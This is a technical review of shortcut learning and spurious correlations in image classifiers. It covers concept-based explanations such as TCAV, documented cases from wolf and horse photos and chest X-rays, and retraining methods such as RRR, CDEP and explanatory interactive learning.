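# Using concepts to find and correct shortcut learning and spurious correlations

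## Shortcuts, and what a concept explanation shows

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to rely on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but is irrelevant to the task itself. A common example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails on a cow at the beach. Such a classifier is a neural network, a long chain of adjustable arithmetic operations that turns an image's pixels into a score for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the operations until the scores match the labels people have given to a large set of example images, and nothing in that procedure distinguishes the cow from the grass. Since 2016, researchers have tried to expose such cues by explaining models in terms that people recognise, and then to remove the model's reliance on them by editing, pruning or retraining the network. This work raises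 the questions of whether an explanation can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected and whether a corrected model has stopped using the cue.

In the example, the grass is the shortcut. The link in the data between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation, and it can break in new pictures. The cow's shape is a core feature because it is part of what the label means. Some shortcuts are artifacts, which are visible traces of how the image was made, such as a ruler beside a mole or the copyright tag that one classifier used to identify horses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among other names for the same problem. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

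### Why training rewards shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, a star was at the top right or bottom left, and a moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance once position no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Developers usually test on a random portion of the same collection they train on, which cannot show which of these rules a network has learned. Telling them apart requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set (out-of-distribution data).

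Several factors lead a network to learn the easy rule. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, penalises a network for giving the correct label too little probability, and Geirhos and colleagues note that it encourages the network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. The optimisation procedure also favours simple functions. A classifier only has to tell the labels apart, so it can use any sufficient difference, even one that has little to do with what a cow is. Collecting more pictures rarely helps, since cows stand on grass in the bigger collection too. The architecture also matters. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the position shortcut in the star and moon task.

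How well a cue predicts the label therefore only partly explains whether a network relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the feature from its input. They generated artificial data with two hidden features. The core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut agreed equally often or less, but they amplified its signal to make it more available. Since even an optimal classifier should give some weight to a correlated cue, they compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance on the shortcut as bias. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the less predictive feature. When the shortcut agreed with the label 85% of the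 time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, deeper networks were more biased.

The same paper derives the trade-off for two-layer networks. Here *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is how far apart the feature sets the two classes, which rises with predictivity. In a purely linear network, the paper's measure of sensitivity is equal for both features, whatever their amplification. With ReLU hidden units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. It can therefore favour a cue that separates the classes half as well if that cue's signal is more than twice as strong. The proof concerns very wide networks and relies on several approximations, so the experiments are stronger evidence. In one experiment on images, ResNet-18, a standard image network, had to classify pictures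 by the colour of a square, with the colour of a circle as the shortcut. When the circle was larger, the network favoured it even where the square was more predictive. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, which may be why classifiers so often rely on them.

### Groups, and a worked example

Ordinary accuracy hides a shortcut because the pictures that would expose it are rare. Researchers bring them out by dividing the data into groups, where a group is the set of images that share both a label and the presence or absence of the shortcut. Two labels and one shortcut make four groups. Take 1,000 images in the proportions that Delzer and Bender use for their experiments, and let the classes be cows and camels. A classifier that uses the background and nothing else gives these results:

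| Group | Images | Answer | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 490 | cow | 100% |
| Cow on sand | 10 | camel | 0% |
| Camel on grass | 10 | cow | 0% |
| Camel on sand | 490 | camel | 100% |

The classifier is right on 980 of 1,000 images, an accuracy of 98%. A perfect classifier would score only two percentage points higher, a difference that is easy to overlook. Average group accuracy, which weights each group equally, is 50%, no better than chance. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 0%. But computing either group measure requires someone to label every test image for grass, so they must already have thought to check for it.

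Two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, recur in this research. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.

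Ordinary training gave them a network with 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds test images and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On the training images the same networks got at least 99.9% right even in the worst group: they had fitted the rare exceptions without acquiring a rule that carried over to new ones. Training accuracy therefore gives no warning. (The remedy Sagawa and colleagues studied, Group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the average.)

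A poor score on the smallest group may only mean that 56 pictures are too few to learn from, so it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. A better test is to compare the model with a statistically optimal classifier, as Hermann and colleagues did. Using images from Waterbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's step by step. The model's accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. It rose again when they reduced the background's area or removed its colour, which links the errors to the background.

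### From heatmaps to concept activation vectors

A heatmap marks how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. If the bright patch covers a cow's flank, the viewer still has to guess whether the model relied on colour, texture or outline. Delzer and Bender point out that this difficulty is worst for cues that occupy the same pixels, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Each heatmap also covers only one image, so someone has to look through many of them to draw a conclusion about a whole class.

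A concept explanation shows what evidence a model used to make a prediction. A concept is a property that people can recognise across many images, such as stripes, snow or a ruler. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the aim as finding out whether a given concept mattered to the prediction and which of several concepts mattered more.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned that into a calculation. An analyst first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random images. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. The analyst then feeds both sets to the trained network and records the activations at one chosen layer, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes there. If the layer has *m* units, each image becomes a point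 in *m*-dimensional space. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find a flat boundary between the striped points and the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. The method doesn't change the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its labels.

To see whether the concept affects a class *k*, let *f*(*x*) be the activations of image *x* at the chosen layer, *h* the function by which the rest of the network turns those activations into the score for class *k*, and *v* the CAV scaled to length one. The conceptual sensitivity of the class for that image is

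*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

which is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move a very small step along *v*. The TCAV score, short for testing with CAVs, summarises this over the class:

TCAV = (number of images of class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (number of images of class *k*)

If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 800 of 1,000 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The formula uses only the sign of *S*(*x*), so a concept that raises the zebra score slightly in every photograph gets the same TCAV score as one that raises it a lot.

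A set of pictures with nothing in common also produces a boundary, a vector and a score. To guard against meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and accept the concept only if the mean differs significantly from 0.5 after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when more than one hypothesis is tested. In one layer of a well-known network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

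They also compared concept scores with heatmaps in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on data with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions then indicated how much it had relied on the picture rather than the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched this estimate. Fifty online workers saw heatmaps for two of the networks and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a poor result for heatmaps, since a caption at the bottom of a picture is the sort of localised cue they ought to show best. But the comparison is uneven, because no workers had to interpret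 TCAV scores, and the experimenters supplied "caption" as a concept because they had added the captions themselves.

A CAV requires named concepts with examples of each. A concept bottleneck model builds named concepts into the classifier, which first scores each concept and then predicts the label from those scores. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need named concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, and people interpret the features afterwards.

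### Encoding is not reliance

A model encodes a concept if an observer can read the concept from its activations, and relies on the concept if changing it changes the output. The accuracy of the linear classifier behind a CAV measures only encoding. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer of a network, while those for objects became more accurate towards the output. Neither finding shows whether the network relies on colours or objects.

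A toy model makes the gap plain. Suppose the last layer has two activations, *a*₁ for cow shape and *a*₂ for grass, and the score for "cow" is 3*a*₁ + 0*a*₂. Anyone can read off from *a*₂ whether the picture contains grass, so the model encodes grass perfectly. Its CAV is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0, and replacing the grass with sand leaves the score where it was. Now let the score be *a*₁ + 3*a*₂. The activations are the same and encode the same two concepts, but this model relies heavily on grass. (Last-layer retraining, one of the correction methods, assumes that biased models look like the second case, with the core feature present and the shortcut overweighted at the end.)

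The toy model also shows how a TCAV score can mislead. If most of the analyst's grass photographs have cows in them, the boundary tilts and the vector might be (0.6, 0.8). For the first model, which ignores grass, the sensitivity is then 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8 on every image. The TCAV score is 1, and repeated runs with other random images would agree, so the significance test would not catch the error. Delzer and Bender take the examples with and without the cue from a single class to keep core features from shaping the boundary. They also adopt a variant by Pahde and colleagues that replaces the linear classifier with the covariance between activations and cue, divided by the variance of the cue. This variant works better on noisy data.

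A more direct way to test whether a model relies on a cue is to edit the image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) defines a spurious score based on such edits. The experimenter takes an image that lacks the cue and that the model does not assign to the cue's class, adds the cue, and records the probability the model now gives to that class. A model counts as normal if this probability stays below 0.1 for all classes and all the cues tested. The edit changes the cue itself, whereas a TCAV score measures sensitivity to a tiny step in activation space that may not correspond to any real image. However, the test only works for cues that someone has already identified and can add to an image.

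### Why "spurious" is a judgement about the task

None of these measurements establishes that a cue is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of that label. But the attribute does predict the label in the training data, where grass predicts "cow" 98% of the time in the worked example. "Non-predictive" must therefore refer to the cases the model is meant to handle, which the data don't identify.

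Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other. Machine learning researchers rarely use this definition. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found it in 12. The objection was that the correlation would not generalise to new data in 126 papers, that it was irrelevant to the task in 104, that it did harm in 80, and that a person would not use it in 53, with some papers giving more than one reason. A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable and would predict tides quite well.

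The thousand photographs of cows and camels show why no statistic computed from the model can settle whether a feature is a shortcut. If the task were to sort landscapes, grass would be the core feature and the cow the shortcut. A network that responds to grass would have the same activations and the same sensitivity to grass under either task, but it would be faulty only if the task were to identify the animals. The standard datasets have such decisions built in. Waterbirds is based on the assumption that water is irrelevant to identifying a waterbird, though a birdwatcher might reasonably disagree. Bell and Wang observe that the link between hair colour and gender in CelebA counts as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, although they think the link is unlikely to cause significant representational harm. They also reproduce an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a freshly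 caught fish, labelled "tench" after the fish's species. The person is irrelevant to that label, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include "angler" or "person", which would make the rest of the picture relevant.

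## The first documented cases, from 2016

Explanation methods became known for exposing shortcuts through a few striking demonstrations on photographs. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* cites two, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow and one that recognised horses by a copyright tag. A series of failures in radiology followed. The cases differ in who knew about the cue beforehand, which affects how much credit the explanation deserves.

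### Wolves, horses and captions

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered versions of the input. For a photograph, it shows which regions counted most towards the label. To test whether such explanations help people, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

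Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

| | Before the explanations | After |
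|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation, presumably because both errors suggested it. No comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. The experiment shows that an explanation can make a planted, visible cue obvious to people who know what a spurious correlation is, but it doesn't show that an explanation can reveal a cue nobody suspected.

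The same paper includes a test on text data that already contained misleading cues. A classifier of newsgroup posts scored 94.0% on the usual test set but 57.3% on a separate set of texts about religion. A second version, trained after the experimenters removed many words that would not generalise, scored 88.6% on the usual test set and 69.0% on the religion texts. Anyone relying on the usual test set would therefore have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both versions side by side were good at picking the better one, but this comparison was possible only because someone had already found and removed the bad words.

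The horse classifier is stronger evidence because nobody had planted the cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique for summarising images. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, and both classifiers had excellent test accuracy. The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels. On a horse photograph, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner.

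About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The benchmark's images came from Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that horse pictures there very often had a copyright watermark, which the challenge's organisers and participants overlooked for years. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision weakened greatly, while the network's was almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Here a heatmap did reveal the shortcut, and the edits showed that the classifier relied on it.

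The neural network also used a shortcut. It required square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only when SpRAy, their method for clustering heatmaps, separated the aeroplane images into groups.

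Heatmaps can also suggest a shortcut that a network does not depend on. This happened in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who trained networks on pictures with captions written into them. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one trained with only correct captions. For cucumbers, reliance shifted from the caption towards the picture as the share of wrong captions rose. TCAV scores matched both patterns. But people who saw the cab heatmaps for the network trained with correct captions judged the caption more important than the picture. The heatmaps came from two methods, and whenever one conveyed the right answer the other did not, so someone who did not already know the answer could not have told which to trust.

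### Hospitals and scanners

In radiology, researchers mostly detected shortcuts by changing which patients they tested the model on, and explanations came afterwards or not at all. These studies report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

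Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%), or Indiana (1.0%). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the new Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This suggests that much of its performance on the combined images came from telling the two hospitals apart.

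To check this, they drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on test images from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on images from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but skewing the pneumonia rates towards NIH instead produced the same pattern.

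A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department perfectly. Zech and colleagues learned why only by looking through the images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues had found the shortcut through an external test and a suspicion about unequal disease rates. The heatmaps located one of the cues, but for the network that identified hospitals rather than the one that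 diagnosed pneumonia.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for similar cues within one health system. Their classifier, trained on 17,587 hip X-rays, detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They could also identify the scanner model perfectly from the same kind of image features. Hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order predicted fractures better on their own (AUC 0.89) than the image did. The researchers then compared the 207 test images showing fractures with images from patients matched on more and more variables, so that the matched variables could no longer help predict a fracture.

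| Matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including body mass index, pain and falls | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

When the recorded variables were all matched, the classifier did no better than chance. This finding came from a suspicion and a list of those variables, without any explanation of the model. *Post hoc Explanations* cites the study as showing that the model relied on the type of scanner, but the test balanced many variables at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

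The classifier's design also made a shortcut likely. Badgeley and colleagues reduced each image to ten numbers that summarised the largest differences between images, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. This summary may well have lost a fine crack in a bone. An earlier model from Adelaide used images cropped to the hip joint and kept at high resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched patients, though its dataset had fewer variables to match on.

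### Chest drains and COVID-19

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and a classifier that relies on it will find patients who are already being treated and miss those who still need treatment. Zech and colleagues had relayed a warning about this in 2018. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured the effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. Labelling the test images for drains showed that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

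The radiologist found the pattern by examining the errors, without using an explanation of the model. The gap alone does not show whether the network relied on drains, because patients with a drain may also have a pneumothorax that is easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) helps separate these two possibilities. Its classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when the X-ray contained a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

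The most extreme datasets were for COVID-19. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the others also produced a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and for the original networks when the researchers counted a Spanish case as positive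 only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The researchers then used two kinds of explanation to identify the cues. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left and right markers, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. The team also trained generative adversarial networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, a difference that real disease would produce, but they also gained or lost markers and had different borders. Finally, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, which shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

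Explanations contributed more here than in the other radiology cases. The way developers had assembled the data gave reason for suspicion, and the external test showed that something was wrong, but the explanations identified particular cues that the researchers could test by editing the images. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a faulty model can pass an external test, because a shortcut that also works at the new hospital will not lower accuracy there. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets.

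Other cues, such as sharpness and contrast, have no location for a heatmap to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. It found that sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a review found one year into the pandemic.

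### X-rays without lungs

Matching and marker swaps require someone to name a cue first. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Mask of truth*, published in a journal in 2025, by removing the part of the image that a doctor would need. They trained separate networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection: the full images, two versions with the lungs blacked out, and two with only the lungs left. In each pair, one version was masked along the outline of the lungs and the other with a rectangle. The rectangle matters because an outline still reveals the shape of the lungs.

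Networks that never saw the area inside the rectangle still detected all five conditions, with an AUC of at least 0.74. Predictions from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam alone had AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77, lower than those of the masked networks for every condition. Networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. A radiology resident with five years of experience found 2 of the 35 cases of disease in the images without lungs. One of these was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the outline of the lungs is removed. The resident also struggled with some full images, partly because he didn't know the direction of the beam, and he was the only reader, so the comparison is rough.

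The masking test showed that the networks could use information outside the lungs, but heatmaps identified only part of it. For an enlarged heart, the heatmaps marked pacemakers, an understandable shortcut because they are common in such patients. On images without lungs, the heatmaps marked areas near the edges where Sourget and colleagues could see no reason for the prediction.

The researchers ran the same test on glaucoma classifiers, using 1,345 photographs of the retina. Without the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease, networks scored close to chance (0.58 and 0.44), which suggested that there was no shortcut outside the disc. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc for one class only, the AUC of a network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from proportions within the disc, not from its size.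 Because the researchers changed the size of the mask and not of the disc itself, the result is only indirect evidence that the network uses disc size. It does mean that a heatmap centred on the disc can't rule out a shortcut, because the network may be using the wrong cue within that area.

### Shortcuts that nobody reported

The papers do not report how many models researchers inspected without noticing a fault, so the published cases cannot be used to estimate how many shortcuts explanations missed. The aeroplane padding and the inverted scanner colours show that capable researchers can overlook a cue even while searching for one. Cues that are easy to see and name, such as a tag, a drain or a pacemaker, are probably also overrepresented in published cases relative to scanner noise.

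Checks based on hospital records can also miss shortcuts. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing test images by recorded attributes cannot expose failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. The Adelaide hip model passed its matching test, but the test covered only the variables in its dataset. To estimate how often explanations miss a shortcut, experimenters have to plant one and keep it secret from the people who check the model, as in the blinded tests of 2022.

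## Retraining a classifier against its explanations, from 2017

Training labels identify which photographs show a horse, but they don't rule out the copyright tag as evidence. A person who objects to a network's explanation can add that missing information. In 2017 researchers began to build such objections into training, either by penalizing the network for using the rejected cue or by adding images that contradict it. The methods differ mostly in what a person has to supply, which ranges from a mask for every image to a short description of each class.

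### Penalising marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty that several later methods reuse, usually under the name RRR. Someone marks the pixels of a training image that should not matter. The mask *A* has the value 1 at each marked pixel and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises, for each image,

*L* = −log *p*(correct label) + λ Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ᵢ Σₖ log *p*ₖ)²

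where *x*ᵢ is pixel *i* and *p*ₖ is the probability the network gives to label *k*. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second measures how quickly the output changes as a marked pixel changes, and λ sets how much that counts. (The full objective also has a small penalty on the size of the network's weights.) An image without marks contributes only the first term, so not every image needs a mask.

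The logarithm matters because the slope of the probability itself almost vanishes once a network is confident. If a pixel has weight *w* in a two-class model, and the model classifies an image with 99% certainty, the slope of the probability is only 0.0099*w*, while the slope of the summed log probabilities has size 0.98*w*. The penalty therefore still works on confident predictions, where shortcuts often cause harm.

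Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. The same design reached 96% on digits without squares, and masking the squares during training raised its test accuracy to the same level. Making the masks took no labour here because the experimenters had placed the squares themselves.

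Accuracy on held-out images is a poor guide to choosing λ if those images contain the same shortcut, since a network that stops using the shortcut scores worse on them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are about the same size. An error of a factor of ten in λ made little difference, but a much larger λ reduced the network to guessing.

They also measured how many masks the method needs, using artificial images that either of two rules could classify equally well. With ordinary training, the network always learned the same rule. Getting it to learn the other rule required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some masked images, 50 were enough.

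RRR computes the gradient of a gradient, which at least doubles the memory that training needs. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) avoided this with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Contextual decomposition splits the network's score into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, β, and the contribution of everything else. CDEP adds the term λ|β − *t*| to the training objective, where *t* is the contribution the group should make, which is 0 for a cue the network should ignore.

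The main test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. A segmentation program divided each image into regions, and a rule marked regions whose colour differed clearly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. This saved the work of drawing masks by hand, but the rule would presumably mark healthy skin on darker patients.

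On test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89. Discarding the training images with patches gave 0.88, so the penalty did very little better than the obvious remedy. RRR scored only 0.75, but Rieger and colleagues had to train it in small batches with little tuning because of memory limits. The most dangerous error would be to call a cancer benign because there is a patch beside it, but the dataset had no images of cancers with patches to test for this.

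### Correcting the model in a loop

Both methods assume that somebody has already decided what to mask. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed collecting the objections while the model learns, an approach they call explanatory interactive learning. Their procedure, CAIPI, repeats these steps:

1. The program trains a classifier on the images labelled so far.
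2. It picks an informative unlabelled image, typically one on which the classifier is unsure.
3. It shows the user the image, the predicted label and a LIME explanation of the prediction.
4. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is not, the user marks the parts that should not have counted.
5. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the image in which that part is randomised or replaced, and adds them to the training set under the same label.

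Marking two regions and making three copies for each adds six images. In these copies the cue varies while the label stays the same, so the cue no longer helps predict the label. Because CAIPI only changes the data, it works with any classifier. Early in training the explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may mislead the user, so Teso and Kersting suggest showing them only after some rounds.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of correction on pictures of clothing with decoy squares. Test accuracy was 48% without correction, 82% with one altered copy per training image and 85% with three. RRR also reached 85%. A program took the place of the human user and marked every decoy perfectly, which people would not do.

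Their larger test concerned a real shortcut. Plant scientists had used a camera that records many wavelengths beyond red, green and blue to photograph 2,410 samples of sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. Some samples were healthy and some were infected with a fungus. A network told them apart with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), which seemed too good for a difficult task. Schramowski and colleagues clustered its heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done for the aeroplanes, and found that it used the agar to identify infected samples even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy ones.

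A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. Based on this judgement, the researchers made a mask for each sample that covered everything except the leaf, then retrained the network with a version of RRR that penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer. To check the result, they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform colour.

| Background of the test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
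|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The uncorrected network's accuracy fell to chance under one replacement but stayed fairly high under the other, so testing a single edit can badly understate how much a model depends on a cue. The corrected network also lost accuracy, perhaps because it still used some of the background or because the artificial images were unfamiliar. For a second network trained on ordinary colour images, Schramowski and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made it ignore the background completely. Ordinary colour images contain less information about the leaf, so that network had less to use in place of the background.

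They also retrained a classifier on horse photographs that included the copyright tag. Its heatmaps stopped highlighting the tag, and accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. The changed heatmaps are weak evidence that the classifier stopped relying on the tag, since the penalty acts directly on the gradients that the heatmaps display. The drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a classifier that ignores the tag loses an easy clue on any tagged horse in the test set.

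In a separate online study, 106 people watched a simulated classifier improve until it made no mistakes. Those who saw its explanations settle on a wrong rule trusted it less than those who saw correct explanations or none. This suggests that users would want to object to a bad explanation, although the participants could not correct anything.

### When the shortcut lies on the object

A pixel mask can separate a cue from an object only if they occupy different pixels. Rieger and colleagues tested a case in which they share pixels. They gave each digit its own colour in the training images and inverted the colours in the test images, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

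| Shortcut | Ordinary training | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square in a corner | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Colour of the digit | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |

All the masks worked against the shortcut in the corner, but RRR did not reduce the network's reliance on colour. CDEP partly corrected it because Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of individual pixels, and a single pixel can show colour but not shape. Few shortcuts can be isolated this way, and the network trained with CDEP still misclassified more than two thirds of the images.

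Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, describe a typical error on such data, in which a network mistakes a zero for a nine because the zero has the colour of the training nines. The heatmap covers the zero, as it should, so a user has no wrong region to mark.

Their solution lets users reject a property instead of an image region. One part of their model turns an image into a table, with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. The other part predicts the class from the table alone. An explanation assigns an importance to every cell, and a user can reject the whole colour column. The training objective combines a penalty on rejected cells with a penalty on rejected pixels, and both penalties can take the RRR form. A rule can apply to one image, one class or the entire dataset, so a user has to state "never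 use colour" only once.

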